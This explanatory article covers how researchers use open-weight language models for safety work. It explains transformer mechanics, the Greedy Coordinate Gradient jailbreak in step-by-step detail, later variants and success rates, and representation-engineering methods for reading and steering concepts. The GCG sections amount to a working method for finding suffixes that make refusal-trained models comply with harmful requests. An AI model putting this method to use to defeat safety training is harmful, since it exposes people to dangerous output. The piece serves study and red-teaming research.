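# Open-weight models in AI safety research: representation engineering and adversarial attacks

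## What are open-weight models, and what can researchers do with them?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model on their own computers indefinitely, without asking the developer. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. By contrast, the weights of ChatGPT and Claude stay on the companies' servers, and users send text in and get text back.

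The distinction matters for AI safety because anyone who has the weights can inspect and change the calculation that produces a model's answers. Since 2023, researchers outside the large companies have used open-weight models to search automatically for inputs that defeat safety training and to look for patterns inside them that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

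*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model works on), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to compute the model's predictions for any input. The definition does not require the training data or training code, which most developers keep private.

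In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to calling open-weight models "open source" because nobody can rebuild one from scratch. Licences can also be restrictive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama, which Meta releases under restrictive conditions, with code for running the model but not for training it.

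A smaller group of developers publishes everything. The Allen Institute for AI released *Olmo 3* (2025) with its training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. Researchers can use these extras to answer questions that they couldn't answer from the finished weights alone. For instance, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) investigates the order in which skills emerge during training, which the final weights don't record, using roughly 20 checkpoints from each of several fully open models.

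At the other end, users of a closed model usually interact with a whole system, which, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, may include hidden instructions, filters on the input and output, web search, or several language models working together. If such a system declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. Some companies offer an intermediate form of access, letting customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights.

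Researchers' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and receive outputs. With white-box access, they can also see and compute with everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients.

### One request through a chat model

When a user types "Suggest a name for a grey cat," the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The software then puts the request into a chat template, a standard frame of marker tokens that show where the user's text starts and stops and where the reply should begin. A system prompt containing the developer's general instructions often goes in front. The result is a single row of tokens, only part of which the user wrote, and the model calculates which token is likely to come next.

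Nearly all current language models do this with an architecture called the transformer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the computation compactly. The model first looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for that token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, the layer makes two additions to it:

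$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn is the attention component, which draws on the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions. It is how information about "grey" gets to the position of "cat". MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. (The equations leave out some details, such as how the model keeps track of word order.)

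The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so after the last layer it holds the embedding plus every layer's output. Because layers pass information to one another by adding vectors to the stream, a researcher can intervene in the same way, by adding or subtracting a vector.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The software picks a token, appends it to the row and runs the model again. The probability of a longer reply is therefore a product. If "Mist" has a probability of 0.2, and "y" has a probability of 0.9 once "Mist" is in place, then the model produces "Misty" with probability 0.18. In general, for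 a reply of $H$ tokens after a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Anyone with the weights can compute this number for any reply they care to write down, including replies the model would almost never give.

The weights stay the same for every request. As the model processes an input, it computes vectors called activations, which differ for every input, layer and token position. In ordinary use, these are discarded once the reply is finished.

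A gradient gives the rate at which one number in a calculation changes as others change slightly. To train a model, the developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The developer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Automated attacks use the same mathematics but hold the weights fixed and vary the input.

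Refusal training comes late in this process. After its initial training on huge quantities of text, a model continues whatever text it receives, including objectionable material. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, either by training on examples of good replies or by training towards the replies that human or automated judges prefer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so that after a harmful request the model assigns most of the probability to openings like "I can't help with that." The weights probably still contain much of what the model learned earlier about the harmful subject.

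### What the weights permit

Having the weights makes five operations possible:

1. Computing gradients with respect to the input. This gives an estimate, for each position in a prompt, of how replacing the token there would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply.
2. Recording activations. A researcher can run a model on a set of true statements and a set of false ones, save the residual stream at every layer, and look for a consistent difference.
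3. Altering activations during a run. The commonest version is steering, which *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as adding a vector that represents a concept to the activations while the model is working; the weights stay as they were.
4. Editing or fine-tuning the weights. The change is lasting, and it can include stripping out the refusal training, which is a central worry about releasing weights at all.
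5. Rerunning an unchanged model years later. A downloaded file stays as it is when the developer moves on to a new version.

A good deal of published research has already failed on the fifth point. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at telling whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Differences in hardware and software can still affect a downloaded model's output, but a researcher can at least record them.

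A researcher with only a chat window can do none of the five. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unusable for research into internal mechanisms, and that open weights are sometimes enough, though some questions also need the training data or code.

### Which models researchers use

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) credits Meta's first LLaMA, released in early 2023, with getting large numbers of people to run language models on their own machines. Safety researchers quickly took up its descendants. Academic groups fine-tuned LLaMA to make the chat models Vicuna and Guanaco, and Meta released Llama 2 Chat that summer after doing its own safety training. A year later, researchers had many more models to choose from. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72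 billion parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had actually used. The table gives the shares for January to June 2026. Papers that use several model families are the better guide here because they are more likely to study the models themselves.

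| Family | Developer | Papers using several families | Papers using one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62.1% | 22.0% |
| Llama | Meta | 41.3% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemma | Google | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Llama's share has been falling, and in 2024 it appeared in 58.7% of the papers that used several model families. But Dunivin counts every scientific field, and Llama's use seems to have held up better in research on refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), from September, uses Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), from November, uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.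 On this evidence, the standard subject in late 2026 is a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, often with eight or nine billion parameters. Researchers probably choose these models largely because small models take little compute to run thousands of times, and because using the same models as everyone else makes results easier to compare.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on December 3, 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached an open model's score on an index of general capability. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best publicly available closed model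 scored 368. Companies may have had stronger private models, which this method cannot detect.

Other measures give longer lags, so three months looks like the optimistic end of the range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

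Most of the research uses models that these figures don't describe. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was released in July 2024 and was the smallest model of its generation; the largest had 405 billion parameters. Even recent papers that use it report results for a small model that is more than two years old.

### Two papers from 2023

Much of the research on open models builds on two papers whose lead author was Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson co-wrote both. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients with respect to the input to search for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a request, makes a chat model comply when it would otherwise refuse. *Representation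 Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes how to record a model's activations to detect concepts such as honesty, and how to alter them to change the model's behaviour.

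## How are universal adversarial suffixes found?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for adversarial suffixes, which are universal if they work on many different requests. It uses gradients to guide a trial-and-error search, replacing one token at a time and looking for replacements that make a compliant reply more probable. The results usually look like gibberish because the search doesn't reward readable text.

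### Why text was hard to attack

By 2023, researchers had been fooling image classifiers automatically for about a decade. A picture is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can compute a gradient and change every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the classifier go wrong. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change "cat" slightly. They have to replace it with a different token, and a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

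An attacker also cannot try every possible suffix. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts vocabulary sizes at about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Even with 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 possible 20-token suffixes.

Earlier methods approached the problem in two ways. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) used the gradient to guess which token swaps would help, and then swapped in real tokens. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) searched the continuous space between tokens and converted points in it back into real tokens. With the second approach, a point that works well may have no real token close to it.

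These methods had some success against older language models. In 2019, researchers used gradient-guided search to find short "universal triggers" that disrupted a model's output on almost any input. Chat models with refusal training were much harder to attack this way. Zou and colleagues cite a paper from earlier in 2023 that reported failing to get reliable attacks from automatic search. People wrote most jailbreaks by hand, which took ingenuity, and the results were brittle.

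### The objective

GCG needs a single number to push down. For each request, the attacker writes an opening that a compliant reply might have. For "Write a poem about rain", it would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything the model receives, including the chat template and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$-token target opening. The loss falls as the probability rises, reaching 0 when the probability is 1. In the earlier example of naming a cat, "Misty" had a probability of 0.18, for a loss of 1.71.

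Zou and colleagues found that the attack works best when its target is an opening that restates the request. A complete answer is a less useful target because a request has many possible answers, and a target that spells out one of them is no use for any other request. If the target is only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, since a request to forget the question and tell a joke will also get a "Sure".

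The method therefore relies on a model continuing to comply once it has started. Sometimes a model produces the opening and then refuses or writes something useless. Researchers count such replies differently, which causes much of the later disagreement about how well GCG works.

### One step of the search

A token is a number in a list, and a gradient with respect to that number would be meaningless because tokens 4,817 and 4,818 may be completely unrelated words. GCG avoids this problem by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of all embeddings gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that the multiplication, unlike the lookup, has a gradient. The paper applies this kind of search to a harmless purpose, finding text that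 strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.

For each suffix position $i$, the gradient $g_i$ with respect to the one-hot vector contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. If $x_i$ is the token there now and $v$ is a possible replacement, then

$$\text{change in loss} \approx g_i[v] - g_i[x_i].$$

The second term is the same for every candidate at that position, so the attacker can rank them by the first term alone. The swaps with the most negative values are the most promising.

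One step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the request with the current suffix, and compute the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient values.
3. Make $B$ copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and compute the actual loss.
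5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

The fourth item is there because the gradient gives only a rough estimate. The estimate would be accurate for a tiny change to the one-hot vector, but swapping a token changes the vector completely.

In the published algorithm, the best copy replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the last suffix in a run isn't necessarily the best one. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore save the suffix that had the lowest loss at any point in the run.

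GCG takes most of this from AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position first and uses the whole batch to test candidates there, whereas GCG draws candidates from every position at once. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor", but in their tests it had a large effect with the same number of model runs.

### A toy example

Suppose someone wants a chat model to answer "Name an animal" with a reply that begins "Blue". The suffix has two tokens, both "!" at first, and the search can use only five tokens: "!", "sky", "paint", "seven" and "the". With the starting suffix, the model gives "Blue" a probability of 0.001, so the loss is 6.91. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

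With $k = 2$, suppose that the gradient puts "sky" and "paint" on the shortlist at both positions. That leaves four candidates. With $B = 3$, the search draws three of them and tests each one:

| Suffix tried | Estimated change in loss | Actual probability of "Blue" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ! sky | −2.6 | 0.006 | 5.12 |
| sky ! | −2.1 | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| paint ! | −1.4 | 0.012 | 4.42 |

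The gradient estimate for "paint !" was the worst of the three, but its actual loss is the lowest, so the search keeps it. The search then computes a new gradient, because the effect of a swap depends on the tokens around it. The second step might find "paint sky", which raises the probability of "Blue" to 0.2 and lowers the loss to 1.61. If no other first token is more likely, and the software always picks the most likely token, the reply will now begin with "Blue".

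A user could get the same result by asking the model to start with a colour. The search is useful only when a model refuses a direct request, and Zou and colleagues note that telling a model to begin with "Sure" is only marginally successful.

### The scale of the real search

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, a shortlist of $k = 256$ at each position, a batch of $B = 512$ and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 ways to swap a single token. At each step, the gradient narrows these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the search runs the model on 512 of them, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the fraction would be about one in 6,000.

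A whole run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates, which is less than half of what a single exhaustive step would need.

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as taking about three times as much compute as testing one candidate, so nearly all the compute in a step goes to testing the batch of candidates. GCG is slow compared with other jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts a run with the original settings at roughly two hours per prompt on a cluster of A100 and A6000 GPUs.

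### One suffix for many requests

To get a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening, and searches for one suffix that lowers the total. If $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request, $p$ is the suffix and $\|$ means joining them together, the problem is

$$\min_{p} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big).$$

In the toy example, the attacker might add the requests "Suggest a hobby" and "Pick a city", again with "Blue" as the target. A suffix that only works by making blue animals more likely would score badly on these two. A suffix about painting the sky would probably do better.

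The steps stay the same, except that the gradients and losses are now sums over all the requests. Zou and colleagues limited the size of each request's gradient before adding it to the others, so that no single request would dominate the choice of swaps. They also started with one request and added another only when the suffix worked on all those so far, because this gave better results than optimizing for all the requests at once. The number of evaluations grows with the number of requests. With 25 requests, each candidate needs 25 evaluations, for a total of 12,800 per step.

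The attacker can add up losses over several models in the same way, provided the models share a tokenizer, so that each token ID stands for the same text in all of them. Zou and colleagues ran the search on two sizes of Vicuna together, and in another run on two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They hoped the resulting suffixes would also work on models whose weights they couldn't access. The suffixes worked on some closed models of the time, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that suffixes from a small Qwen model mostly failed outside the Qwen family.

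Suffixes can become somewhat universal even when they are optimised for only one request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma2-2B, each optimised with GCG for a single AdvBench request. Most worked on at least a few other requests, but some were far more universal than others.

### The 2023 results on AdvBench

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the method. Half of it is a set of 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. In this test the optimised tokens make up the whole prompt, so it measures control over the output more than the ability to get round a refusal. The other half is a set of 500 harmful instructions, called behaviours, for which any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counts as a success.

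They compared GCG with the three earlier optimisers on the first 100 items of each half. They also trained a single suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 that the search hadn't used. These were the attack success rates:

| Model and test | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B, a separate suffix for each behaviour | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
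| Vicuna-7B, one suffix on 100 new behaviours | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, a separate suffix for each behaviour | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, one suffix on 100 new behaviours | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ failed almost completely, even with 16 parallel attempts each per target. AutoPrompt did much better, and matched GCG closely on Vicuna's behaviours. GCG's search over every position at once gave it an advantage on the harder tests, which were the exact strings and all the tests on Llama 2.

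Vicuna was an easy target even in 2023. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent it 50 AdvBench requests without any attack, it gave harmful answers to 24% of them, while Llama 2 gave none. The 84% success rate of a single string against Llama 2 is therefore more impressive, especially since Meta had put that model through its own safety training.

Oddly, the universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for each request separately. This may be because a search on one request can settle on tokens that make the target opening likely without getting the model to comply, and tokens that do this for 25 requests at once are harder to find. The extra evaluations may also have helped.

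### How the method has changed

More than 30 methods now build on GCG. Many keep its basic loop and change one of the choices that Zou and colleagues made without much testing.

One such choice was to put the tokens at the end. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 50 AdvBench requests and tried inserting five optimised tokens at every possible place in each, running 100 steps of GCG on Llama 2 per place. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. This is slightly weaker evidence against the end than it seems, because a request of 15 tokens has 16 possible places, and by chance the end would come first only about three times in 50. But when they spread the tokens over places chosen using a quick measurement of the model's attention, success rose by 14% on average across several GCG-type attacks.

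*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports more mixed results from a simpler comparison, which optimised tokens either before or after the request on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often with the tokens at the front on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%), but at the end on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%). On Vicuna, tokens optimised for the front succeeded on 83% of requests, and on 99% if the attacker could also try the same tokens at the end. Because the best position varies by model, testing only one position will tend to make a model look safer than it is.

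The starting suffix also affects the search. GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks. I-GCG (2025), a successor, starts from suffixes that worked on easy requests when it searches for ones that work on hard requests. It can also change several tokens in a single step.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that GCG keeps only the current best candidate, which may not lead to a good final suffix. They replaced the usual single run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then picked four of the resulting suffixes and ran each for another 50. With Llama 2 as the target, this raised the success rate of a universal suffix from 43.7% to 78.7% on the 200 test requests in HarmBench, another standard set, using the same total number of steps.

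Besides broadening the search, Xiao and colleagues compared suffixes by the requests on which each did worst, because a good average can include failures on hard requests. When they used this rule at only one of the two points of selection, the success rate was 55.0% or 65.2%, depending on which point. In the same experiment, I-GCG scored 29.8% on Llama 2 before they added the broader search, which is worse than the method it was meant to improve, so gains in one set-up evidently don't always carry over to another.

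Other researchers have changed the objective. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a version called GCG-REINFORCE, which feeds an automated judge's verdict on the reply back into the search. This addresses cases where the model says "Sure" and then refuses. But the search can also find replies that fool the judge, and the same paper argues that such judges are already unreliable measures of robustness.

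Some of the improvement has come from fixing bugs. GCG works on token numbers, but chat service users can only type text, which the tokenizer may split differently. If a request ends in "cat" and the suffix starts with the token "s", the tokenizer may merge the two into the single token "cats", and the model never receives the sequence that the search found. Existing tools checked the suffix by itself and missed such mergers at its edges. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attack research, checks the entire conversation. It caught sequences that typed text could not produce in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. This check and other tokenization fixes together raised success rates by up to 28% without changing the attack itself.

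*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised stronger optimisers than any of the 30 or more published ones researchers gave them to start from.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Later tests of plain GCG give very different numbers, even for the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked:

| Study | Requests | What counted as success | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
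| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | A reasonable attempt to comply | 56% | 99% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GPT-4's verdict | 40% | 91% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | No refusal phrase in the reply | 34% | 90% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same 50 | Qwen3-30B's verdict | 18% | 34% |
| Menon and Cheng | 100 from JailbreakBench | Gemma 4's verdict | not tested | 54% |

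The third and fourth rows come from the same attack on the same requests, scored in different ways. Keyword matching, which many GCG studies have relied on, counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase like "I'm sorry". Nguyen and colleagues show that this can be badly wrong, using a different attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. That attack scored 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they read, 31 just translated the request back into English.

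The Qwen3 judge is stricter, counting a reply as a success only if it does not refuse and is specific and convincing enough to score above a threshold. Nobody checked that judge against human labels, so its figures could be too low. The true rates probably lie in between. The newer studies also used shorter searches, with 250 steps in both Nguyen et al. and Menon and Cheng.

GCG also works on models released after 2023. On Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 74% by keywords and 28% with the stricter judge.

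GCG seems to succeed less often on larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran only ten steps of GCG, with a batch of 128, on three sizes of Qwen2.5, and counted an attack as successful if any step produced a harmful reply. The success rate on HarmBench fell from 99% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion. All three models had similar training, so size is the most likely reason for the difference.

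In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a steeper drop. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 4.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They suggest that larger models are harder to search because the loss changes less smoothly as tokens change. But the three models come from different developers, and gpt-oss-20b also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may make an agreeable opening less useful. The researchers also ran GCG for only 200 steps with a batch of 100. The 4.0% result is evidence that a short run of GCG does poorly on gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't show much about what a determined attacker could do.

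A success rate also needs a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the original 50 requests 100 times each, with no suffix or other trick. The Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, compared with 18% for a single reply to each GCG prompt. Some of those replies were incoherent, and judging 100 replies per request gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Even so, the model refused less reliably than a single try would suggest.

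Attacks that need much less computing can match GCG too. Menon and Cheng found that rewriting a request once in persuasive language worked 61% of the time on Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, compared with 53% for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B with ready-made jailbreak templates, using about a seventeenth of the computing GCG needed.

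## How does representation engineering read and steer a model's internal concepts?

Representation engineering treats a concept such as honesty as a direction in a model's activations. Researchers find the direction by comparing activations from contrasting inputs. They can then use it to score how strongly the concept is present in new text (called reading) or to steer the model. Unlike GCG, which changes the prompt to get a different reply, steering can change the model's reply to the same prompt.

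### Concepts and circuits

The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its smallest parts. Its researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons or features that carry out a specific task, such as choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues call this approach bottom-up and their own top-down. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between individual neurons and another through patterns of activity across large populations of neurons.

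*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* gives practical reasons for starting with high-level representations rather than circuits. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, and some networks keep working surprisingly well after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if each behaviour depends on a fixed chain of parts. But the paper's main argument is about the right level of explanation. Someone could in principle understand a computer program from its assembly code, or human psychology from neurotransmitters, but this usually wouldn't be a useful approach. The paper argues that research on circuits should continue and eventually connect with the top-down approach.

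The superposition hypothesis gives another technical reason to look at many neurons at once. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret. These directions also overlap, so steering along one may disturb others.

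Christopher Potts of Stanford defends bottom-up interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good answer to people who think circuits research is hopeless, but a weaker one to Zou and colleagues, who argued that a neuron-level explanation would often be the wrong one to use even if somebody had it.

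Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the 2023 paper, argued against mechanistic interpretability again in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The article notes that Google DeepMind had just scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders, a leading technique for splitting activations into separate features. Some of the dispute is about terminology, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts "concept-based" work as part of the field, alongside reverse engineering. Concept-based researchers first propose a concept and then look for something in the network that matches it. This is much quicker than reverse engineering, but they can only find concepts they thought to look for.

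Representation engineering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Bartoszcze and colleagues say the evidence that some concepts work this way is much stronger than the evidence that all of them do.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

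Zou and colleagues named their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps.

1. Choose contrasting inputs and put them into a task template. For truthfulness, the template gives a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For a behaviour such as lying, the template tells the model to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one, and then supplies the same statement in both cases.
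2. Run the model and record its activations. For a concept, the default is to record the last token of the template, where the model is about to say how much of the concept there is. For a behaviour, the researchers record every token of the reply, because the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.
3. Find the direction that best separates the activations.

Accuracy depends heavily on the template. It fell sharply when the researchers fed in scenarios without one and looked for a direction corresponding to how pleasant each scenario was.

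For the third step, they usually pair up the inputs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale the differences to the same length:

$$d_i = \frac{h(s_i) - h(s_i')}{\lVert h(s_i) - h(s_i') \rVert}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the activation for input $s$ at the chosen layer and token. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector, $v$. Typically, 5 to 128 pairs are enough.

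If the pairs differ mainly in the concept, most of the variation in the differences should come from the concept. The pairs can even be random, because PCA finds an axis regardless of which way along it each difference points. It would be a problem if they all pointed the same way, because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences had in common. For behaviours, where the researchers know which run was which, they reverse every other difference to avoid this.

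Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it finds the axis without labels, but they still need a few labelled examples to tell which end means "more truthful" and to choose a layer.

A simpler method, for researchers who do have labels, is to take a difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S^{+}|}\sum_{s \in S^{+}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^{-}|}\sum_{s \in S^{-}} h(s)$$

$S^{+}$ is the set of inputs with the concept and $S^{-}$ is the set without it. The score for a new input $x$ is the dot product $h(x) \cdot v$.

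The choice of method can matter more for steering than for reading. The researchers compared five ways of finding a direction for the pleasantness of scenarios in Llama-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, which fits a classifier to labelled activations, gave the most accurate scores, but steering along its direction changed the model's output very little. The difference of means did best overall in the tests, which included removing the direction to see whether accuracy fell. Most later work on character uses this method.

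### Adding, removing and conditional steering

Once there is a direction, Zou and colleagues consider three things to do with it. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the altered one, they are:

$$\text{Add or subtract:} \quad h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

$$\text{Add conditionally:} \quad h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$$

$$\text{Project out:} \quad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

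The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction is ordinary steering, and projecting it out is directional ablation. The conditional version pushes an activation further up if its score is positive and further down if it is negative. The researchers used it with a harmfulness direction, because adding that direction for every request made the model refuse more of the harmless ones.

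As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers (real ones have thousands). Two cheerful sentences give (4, 5) and (6, 4), and two gloomy ones give (2, 0) and (2, 1). The cheerful mean is (5, 4.5) and the gloomy mean is (2, 0.5), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). PCA on the two paired differences gives nearly the same direction, (0.61, 0.79).

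Now a new sentence produces the activation (5, 0). Its score is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The cheerful sentences average 6.6 and the gloomy ones 1.6, so the new sentence is on the gloomy side of the midpoint, 4.1. With $\alpha$ = 5, the operations do the following:

| Operation | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Add 5v | (8, 4) | 8 |
| Subtract 5v | (2, −4) | −2 |
| Project out v | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |

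A score of 0 means "neutral" only if the researcher has centred the scores so that it does. Here, 0 is lower than the gloomy average, so projecting out the direction to remove cheerfulness may produce a sentence gloomier than any in the data. The conditional operation would also go wrong, pushing even the gloomy sentences towards cheerfulness because their scores are positive.

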